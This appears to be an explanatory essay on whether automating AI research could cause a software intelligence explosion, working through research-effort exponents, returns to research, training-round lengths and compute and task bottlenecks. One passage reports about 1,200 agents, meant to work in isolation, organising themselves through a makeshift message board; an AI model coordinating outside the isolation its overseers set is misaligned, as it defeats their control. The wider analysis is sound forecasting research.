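Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers adds 20 million AI researchers. Its workforce would be about 10,000 times larger, but its research would not necessarily go 10,000 times faster. Economists often assume that the pace of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and the exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers help. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.

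| λ | Speedup from 10,000 times more researchers | Speedup from 100 times more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

The last column is roughly what the company would get if each expert cost a hundred times more to run. If λ is 0.3, a hundredfold error in the headcount changes the result only fourfold. So the value of λ can matter more than whether the country has 200,000 AI copies or 20 million.

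Estimates of λ vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that technological progress would go ten times faster with about 21.5 times the research effort, which implies a λ of 0.75. The paper adds that λ should be closer to 1 for AI, because all copies of a model are equally able, while a growing human workforce may have to take on less able people.

Chan and colleagues use 1.4, the average of estimates for three areas of AI research. With a workforce 10,000 times larger, this value would make progress about 400,000 times faster, or a year's progress every 80 seconds. That is absurd, since a large training run alone can take months. Chan and colleagues warn that such formulas may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, because economists have checked them only against growth rates of a few percent a year.

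The economist Phil Trammell proposes a way to repair the formula in his July 2026 paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at any moment. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. If the tools can make use of only 200,000 researchers, a workforce of 20 million achieves no more than 200,000 would.

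One reason for the limit is that some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers describe the effect with Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If a fraction *f* of the work can go *S* times faster, the speedup of the whole is:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

If 40 percent of a project goes 90 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.65 times faster. Suppose a company can divide 95 percent of a project among any number of copies, but has to do the other 5 percent in sequence. Twenty million copies would finish it about 20 times faster than one copy, and so would 20,000. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes this limit as a hard upper bound on what parallel work can achieve. Faster copies could shorten the sequential part where it consists of thinking, but would help much less where it consists of waiting for experiments,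 especially if the company is short of compute to run them.

Coordination is another limit. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Identical copies have an advantage because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over from people, though there would still be a limit. Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate without much help. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, organised themselves through a makeshift message board. But that is far fewer than a million agents, and the incident doesn't show whether they could divide up a research programme.

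Identical copies also tend to miss the same things. If a thousand researchers think independently and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing an idea, at least one is almost certain to notice it. If a thousand copies all think alike, either they all notice it or none of them does, so the chance of success is still 1 percent. Real copies fall between these cases because some randomness goes into each answer. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to train AI teams to think more diversely than human teams, but says that today's copies are much less diverse.

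The copies could also do more than their number suggests. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If the copies are better than Nobel laureates, they may succeed where any number of ordinary researchers would fail. Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start a rival company, which might also speed up progress.

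The effect of a growing workforce depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating it improve. Trammell finds that if they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being developed, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

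Trammell thinks that automated research will probably still lead to a technological explosion. But he objects to the usual evidence for it, and especially to forecasts of when it will come, because hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size new agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

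## Could AI that does AI research make progress accelerate sharply?

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can enlarge their own workforce through their results. If they find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has, and the larger workforce then looks for the next improvement. Improvements that make each copy more capable have a similar effect. This loop doesn't require new hardware, so a software-driven intelligence explosion could in principle happen in an existing datacenter.

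Ideas tend to get harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Even with AI doing AI research, progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a company that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. The table shows two cases, one in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes one and a half times as many.

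| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Time | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows in the first because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, and it speeds up in the second because the work grows by only 50%. If the work exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

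### The equation

Chan and colleagues put the same contest into an equation that economists use to study innovation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, including algorithms, data and code. On one possible scale, *A* doubles when a company can get the same performance from half the computing. *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises. *E* is the amount of research labour, counted in human equivalents. The exponent λ describes how much additional labour helps, as in the estimates of what a larger workforce could achieve. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave out limits on computing and data.

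Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, meaning the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

(1/*A*) × *dA/dt* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

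Once AI does all the research, better software itself supplies more labour. Chan and colleagues assume that labour rises in proportion to software quality, so that *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

(1/*A*) × *dA/dt* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on *A* alone. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Researchers call the ratio *r* = λ/β the "returns to research effort", so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

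To keep the growth rate steady while software quality doubles, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). With automated research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the labour. If *r* is 1.39, a steady pace requires only 1.65 times the labour, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.79, a steady pace requires 2.4 times the labour, so progress slows down.

### Seventeen months or six and a half years

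Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training.

The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. The total is:

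4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, the software is 512 times better and the growth rate is more than ten times today's, so a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

If λ is 0.8 and everything else stays the same, each doubling takes about 16 percent longer than the one before. Nine doublings then take about six and a half years, compared with a little under three and a half at a constant pace, and the growth rate at the end is roughly a quarter of today's. A moderate change in λ, which is uncertain, is therefore enough to change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

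The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. In the next table, *r* stays at 1.39 while λ and β change together. The last two columns show how much better the software has to become before the growth rate is ten times today's, and how long this takes.

| λ | β | Improvement in software | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 512-fold (9 doublings) | 17 months |
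| 1.00 | 0.72 | about 4,000-fold (12 doublings) | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | about 17 million-fold (24 doublings) | 44 months |

Progress accelerates in every row, but in the last row, software would have to improve 17 million-fold on the same chips. It could reach a physical or practical limit long before that. An estimate of *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion would be fast or get very far.

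### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Chan and colleagues take both exponents from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They average the central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

The method compares how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. If the efficiency of AI programs doubles twice while research effort doubles once, *r* is 2. Ho and Whitfill measured improvement by the drop in the computing or data a program needs to reach a given performance. For effort, they counted the papers published in each area, using the scholarly database OpenAlex, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

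The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two areas start at 0.73 and 0.38. The data favour acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown, even if we accept all the method's assumptions.

Forethought reported similar figures, with central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. It also listed estimates for three older branches of computing: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best way to use limited resources), and 3.5 for programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The spread suggests that returns differ greatly between kinds of software, and the estimate for chess was below the threshold.

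Forethought's figures agree with Ho and Whitfill's, but the agreement adds little support because Forethought took its figures from earlier work by Epoch AI, for which Ho and Whitfill also wrote. Both sets of figures come from the same kind of calculation and share its weaknesses.

### Problems with the data

The most serious weakness is that AI companies were buying far more computing power during the years the data cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Some software improvements also work best at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same researchers would probably achieve less, so the historical value of *r* may be too high for a loop that runs on software alone.

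Ho and Whitfill also calculated *r* counting computing as part of the research effort, using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it takes up roughly that share of research spending. This gives an *r* of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold, although their estimate for language models based on counting papers is well above it.

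Even the estimate of 0.96 assumes that computing grows along with labour. If computing stays fixed and contributes two-thirds of the research effort, only the remaining third benefits from the growing AI workforce. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. The same adjustment to Chan and colleagues' example would stretch nine doublings from 17 months to more than 23 years. The right adjustment depends on how well labour can replace computing. Two versions of the model in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave opposite results.

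Counts of papers or authors are also a poor measure of labour, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers' work, but adding every vision paper would include much that has nothing to do with language. Figures for a single company leave out what it learns from academic research, which may make *r* too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort behind the same improvement.

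The measure of progress is no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each area, so they assumed that the rate was constant. They point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. Most estimates also leave out better tools for using a model and improvements made after the main stage of training. Including these could raise *r*.

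A deeper problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, while the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. More efficient training gives a company a more capable model with the same computing power, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill allow labour to grow as *A*^*c*, where *c* is an unknown constant. Progress then accelerates if *c* × *r* > 1. With an *r* of 1.39, *c* must be above 0.72, and progress slows down if it is below that.

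*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the efficiency figures. It argues that three estimates of how fast efficiency doubles agree on six to eight months only by coincidence. It calls the two estimates for training misleading, for different reasons. It accepts the third, which concerns running costs, but attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If that is right, making AI researchers cheaper to run depends partly on first training a better large model, which takes much more time and computing power than rewriting a program.

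A λ of 1.40 gave an absurd speedup for a very large workforce, and it is hard to believe even for a small one, since it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic. They explain that the data can't separate λ from β, and hope that the ratio between them is still about right. But Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months depends on the separate values, and rises to 23 months if λ is 1 and *r* stays the same.

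These errors point in different directions, and no one has measured their size. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the existing records will not help much and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposal is to assign computing budgets to researchers at random and measure how much progress each group makes. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

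### The first jump in speed

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from today's pace of progress. But if a company went from a few thousand human researchers to millions of AI researchers, progress could speed up at once, before the feedback loop had completed a single cycle. Eth and Davidson think the time for software to double might fall from about six months to a month or two when AI takes over the research, though they call this a ballpark figure.

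The size of this first jump can matter as much as the value of *r*. The table below gives the time for nine doublings with β at 1.01, starting from 4.5 months and from one month.

| First doubling | λ | Nine doublings | The tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.4 | 17 months | 12 days |
| 4.5 months | 0.8 | 6.5 years | 17 months |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 4 months | 3 days |
| 1 month | 0.8 | 17 months | 4 months |

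In the last row, progress slows from the start, yet the software still becomes 512 times better in 17 months, just as it does in Chan and colleagues' accelerating example. Knowing that *r* was below 1 would be little comfort to a society that had to cope with such a change. Forethought gives a similar case. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes roughly 30 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including more and better chips. The improvement would come when AI was already extremely capable.

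With an *r* of 3, by contrast, the doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the 30-fold improvement would take about ten weeks. The time taken differs between the two cases by a factor of four over the first five doublings, and by far more after that.

The jump need not happen all at once, because AI will probably automate most of the research before it automates all of it. The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published with the scenario *AI 2027* therefore divides the process into stages. The first is a "superhuman coder" that can do all the programming in AI research, and the next is a "superhuman AI researcher" that can also do the rest. The forecast estimates how long each stage would take people without AI's help, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. In the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in less than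 a year.

This method doesn't depend on a single value of *r*, but it needs other numbers that are just as hard to establish. Suppose that unaided people would take five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If AI makes research five times faster at the start of this stage and 25 times faster by the end, and the speedup grows steadily as the work advances, the stage takes about six months. If the speedup grows only from two to five, it takes about 20 months. Both the five years and the speedups are guesses about systems that nobody has built. Dividing the forecast into stages makes these assumptions easier to see, but they remain hard to check.

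### How long each round takes

In the equation, each improvement adds to the workforce immediately, but in practice a company has to finish, test and deploy a new model before the model can do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines what shape an intelligence explosion can take.

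Chan and colleagues' example can show the difference. Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more, so suppose that every round takes exactly three months and that the workforce improves only at the end of each round. Everything else stays the same, including λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and the initial rate of research.

| Time since full automation | Software quality, continuous improvement | Software quality, three-month rounds |
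|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| 9 months | 5 | 3 |
| 15 months | 54 | 9 |
| 18 months | 1,900 | 18 |
| 21 months | no finite value | 40 |
| 27 months | no finite value | 380 |

With three-month rounds, the growth rate reaches ten times today's after 27 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates strongly, with the software improving by about 40 percent in the first round and about 250 percent in the ninth. But at 18 months, the software is only about a hundredth as good as it would be with continuous improvement.

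The middle column has no values after 18 months because each doubling takes only 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, and even an endless series of them would take only 19 months in total. According to the equation, the software would therefore become infinitely good 19 months after full automation, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord shows that when improvement comes in rounds, a singularity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the gains to add up without limit. Rounds of a fixed length therefore can't produce a singularity, however large the gain in each round. If each round takes three months, for example, only six fit into the first 19 months, and six finite gains add up to a finite total.

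If successive rounds of improvement take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so an endless series of them can't fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this second kind in 1985. Suppose that AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

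Whether a singularity occurs depends surprisingly little on the size of the gains. Even a small fixed gain in each round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but otherwise no gain is large enough, even one that multiplies the software's quality by an ever-growing factor.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can already rewrite its own scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions, in seconds, but a scaffold can improve only so far while the model inside it stays the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and use, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Each of these times could shrink a great deal and still have a minimum above zero.

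He therefore expects something less extreme than a singularity. Progress would speed up while AI replaced people and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, software might improve by a roughly constant percentage in each one. That would be exponential growth, as today, but much faster. Progress would eventually level off as the room for improvement ran out.

### Why the acceleration has to end

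People can use the equation without believing that software will become infinitely good. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well for a few hours, even though it implies that they would eventually outweigh the Earth. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinitely good software, and says the important question is whether the models fit a substantial part of the process. If a model held until software was a thousand times better and then failed completely, it would still have described something very important.

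The equation gives an infinite result because it sets no minimum time for a round of research and no upper limit on *A*. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because there is some best possible way to use a given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, each further improvement takes more labour than the previous one added.

Progress could stop well before that point. Ord lists several possible limits. The best neural network might be much less capable than some other kind of program that nobody has invented. The training data might contain too little about skills that people seldom put into words. The first automated researchers might also have weaknesses that keep them from finding what they need to improve further. An intelligence explosion could therefore end with systems far better than today's at some things but still worse than people at others.

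This is more likely than the equation implies because of what the equation measures. Ord observes that a model in which *A* stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even an infinite number of copies of it would arguably make little difference to the world. But an efficiency model could understate what would happen, since the AIs doing the research could make their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making them cheaper.

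Nobody could predict the outcome from a few months of rapid progress either. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, its growth rate would be rising. But progress that continued in this pattern would never lead to a singularity, and it could level off at any point. Measuring *r* for a while has the same limitation, because what happens later depends on values of *A* that the researchers have not reached. Ord thinks that such measurements are still evidence, and that people should also track how *r* is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

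In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to make a forecast that accounts for the limit on how far software can improve. Their answer depends on that limit, the size of the first jump in speed, and the value of *r*. They guessed about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

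A tenfold speedup could be dangerous even without further acceleration or a singularity. As Ord notes, it would bring a decade of progress every year.

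## What could hold that acceleration back?

The simple feedback model includes only research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI companies also need chips for experiments, training data, and months to train each model, and AI may be unable to do some of their work for a long time. If any of these becomes a bottleneck as the automated workforce grows, adding more AI researchers will achieve little.

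### Compute for experiments

Researchers rarely know in advance which change to a model will help, so they train it with and without the change and compare the results. Every comparison uses chips. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that, past a certain point, adding more AI researchers would make no difference, because a company wouldn't have enough chips to run their extra experiments. As the easy ideas run out, each improvement also takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed set of chips would slow down.

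The force of this objection depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might rule out nine ideas by reasoning and test only the tenth. Economists measure this kind of replacement by the "elasticity of substitution", the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 percent. They often use a formula in which the elasticity, σ (sigma), is constant:

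*Y* = [*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *w* is the weight of compute. *Y*, *K* and *L* are multiples of today's levels, so each starts at 1. With fixed compute, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to *Y* = 2*L*/(1 + *L*). Tripling labour then makes progress 1.5 times as fast, nine times the labour makes it 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double the pace. The table gives the speedup for other elasticities.

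| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the elasticity makes only a modest difference to the speed of progress. With 10,000 times the labour, roughly the result of adding 20 million AI researchers to a staff of 2,000, progress is nine times faster at an elasticity of 1 than at 0.8. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 at 0.8.

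In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, progress on today's chips could speed up at most about fivefold. Other estimates that Davidson cites range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum speed-up anywhere between 2 and 100 times.

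### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will use much more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2 means the company will use four times as much compute per employee, while an elasticity of 0.5 means it will use only 41 percent more.

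Measuring compute by the raw amount of calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that level, research labour could easily replace compute, and compute would set no ceiling. Measuring it by the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

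The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. The companies devoted a growing share of their spending to research compute, as one would expect if raw compute can replace labour. But that share grew even though large experiments became more expensive, which suggests that labour was a poor replacement for them.

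Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. For the second version, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the calculation also holds training compute fixed, only staff numbers can vary. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

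The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 would put a ceiling on the pace, although with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

### Are small experiments enough?

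AI researchers could make a lot of progress on a fixed set of chips if small experiments can show what works in the largest models. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because a company that uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models must also run its experiments on more capable models.

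He answers that researchers could extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. If tests a thousandth the size of the largest training run are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model, but a fixed thousandfold advantage would not change whether an explosion occurs. Small tests would remove the ceiling only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from them. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and could plausibly learn to do it better, but that small experiments may reveal little about much larger models.

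Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were essential, he writes, algorithmic progress should have slowed down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time and could have partly compensated for the drop in experiments.

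Davidson gives several reasons not to apply the manufacturing figures to AI research. Most of those figures describe what happens within a year or so, when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input has become abundant, and estimates of the elasticity are closer to 1. Davidson thinks that millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

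The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. Guesses from such a small sample are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a ceiling of 2 or 5 is hard to believe, because better workers could exceed it without adding more of them.

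Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. But in his formula, compute is a larger constraint at the lower end of this range. With equal weights and 100 times the labour, research speeds up sixfold at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with tenfold at 1. With 10,000 times the labour, the speedups are 15-fold and 100-fold. So if a company could deploy 20 million AI researchers as soon as it automated research, the shortage of compute would matter from the start.

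He puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines an explosion as software gains in less than a year that are equivalent to using 100,000 times more training compute, without any new hardware. Many other definitions require a much smaller change.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

Extrapolation from small experiments is most likely to fail when an improvement works much better in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues studied how common such improvements have been. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the innovations Gundlach's team studied made training 6,930 times more efficient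 between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of only 2.6.

A 2.6-fold improvement over 11 years means efficiency doubled about every eight years. Other studies Tadepalli cites found doublings every eight or nine months. If the supply of chips stopped growing and only the smaller part of the progress continued, the returns to research effort would be about 0.1, far below the 1 needed for acceleration.

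That would be too pessimistic, because a fixed supply of chips would still be as large as today's. A new design that works best in large training runs would bring whatever benefit it has at today's scale. Researchers would lose the additional gain that existing designs bring when runs get even larger. The factor of 2,700 includes both gains, so it doesn't show how much of the progress would stop.

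The result is a bigger problem for the idea that researchers can learn from small experiments. Suppose a new method saves 2 percent of the compute in a small test and 50 percent in the largest training run. Researchers who ran only small tests might mistake the 2 percent for chance and abandon the method. If the most valuable ideas are like this, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth, and even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for access to many chips.

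### Tasks that AI can't do

A few tasks that AI can't do could also limit the speed of the whole process, by the logic of Amdahl's law. If AI instantly finishes nine of ten equally large and necessary tasks, the human researchers can all work on the tenth, which makes progress only ten times faster.

Tadepalli gives a more general formula for the greatest possible speedup when AI labour is unlimited:

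greatest speedup = 1 / (1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, *s* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When σ is zero, no amount of work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. When σ is higher, plenty of well-written code and careful analysis can, for instance, partly make up for having few people to choose the experiments.

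| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so an explosion can continue if AI learns them quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates this speed from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He then removes the 54 percent of the horizon's growth that he attributes to increases in training compute.

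In his central estimate, each doubling of total research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The efficiency of running AI rises 2.1-fold per doubling, just enough to keep up. An explosion needs both, so in his model the likely obstacle is running costs, more than tasks that only people can do.

These estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Running costs were the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest gains. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so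 it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the process first.

The 11-fold figure probably understates how hard the remaining tasks are, because Tadepalli measures difficulty only by how long a task takes a person. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to decide which of several experiments is worth running. His method would count that as work AI can already do, although METR found in its own tests that AI lags behind people in this kind of judgment. If such decisions make up 5 percent of research and AI never gets better at them, the maximum speedup is 20-fold at an elasticity of zero and about 2,200-fold at 0.61.

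Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reach a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. Their model, from the paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), includes hardware and ordinary production as well as software. In it, AI speeds up research in several fields at once, and the additional output funds more research. They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 percent of the tasks in every sector.

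This low figure assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so work that only people can do never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to matter in practice. While the tasks left to people grew slowly, each additional AI worker would add less to output, and the acceleration would fade. They show that AI can offset this effect if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept this is possible in principle, but say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow AI research.

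### Months of training

Even if AI did every research task instantly, a company would still have to wait for its new models to finish training. In the earlier example, three-month rounds delayed a tenfold speedup by ten months. Starting a new run every month wouldn't remove the delay, because each finished model would be based on what the researchers knew three months earlier.

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can keep improving the same model after its main training, for example by giving it more practice on difficult problems or better tools. But a fundamentally different network design usually means training from scratch, so a company that only improved an existing model would eventually be unable to use some of its researchers' best ideas.

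More efficient training can also shorten training runs. If software became 512 times more efficient, as in the earlier example, a company could repeat a three-month run in about four hours, but it would only get another model like the old one. To make progress, it would have to use some of the gain to train a better model. If it split the gain equally between a shorter run and a better model, it could train a model with about 23 times as much effective compute (the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the software) in four days.

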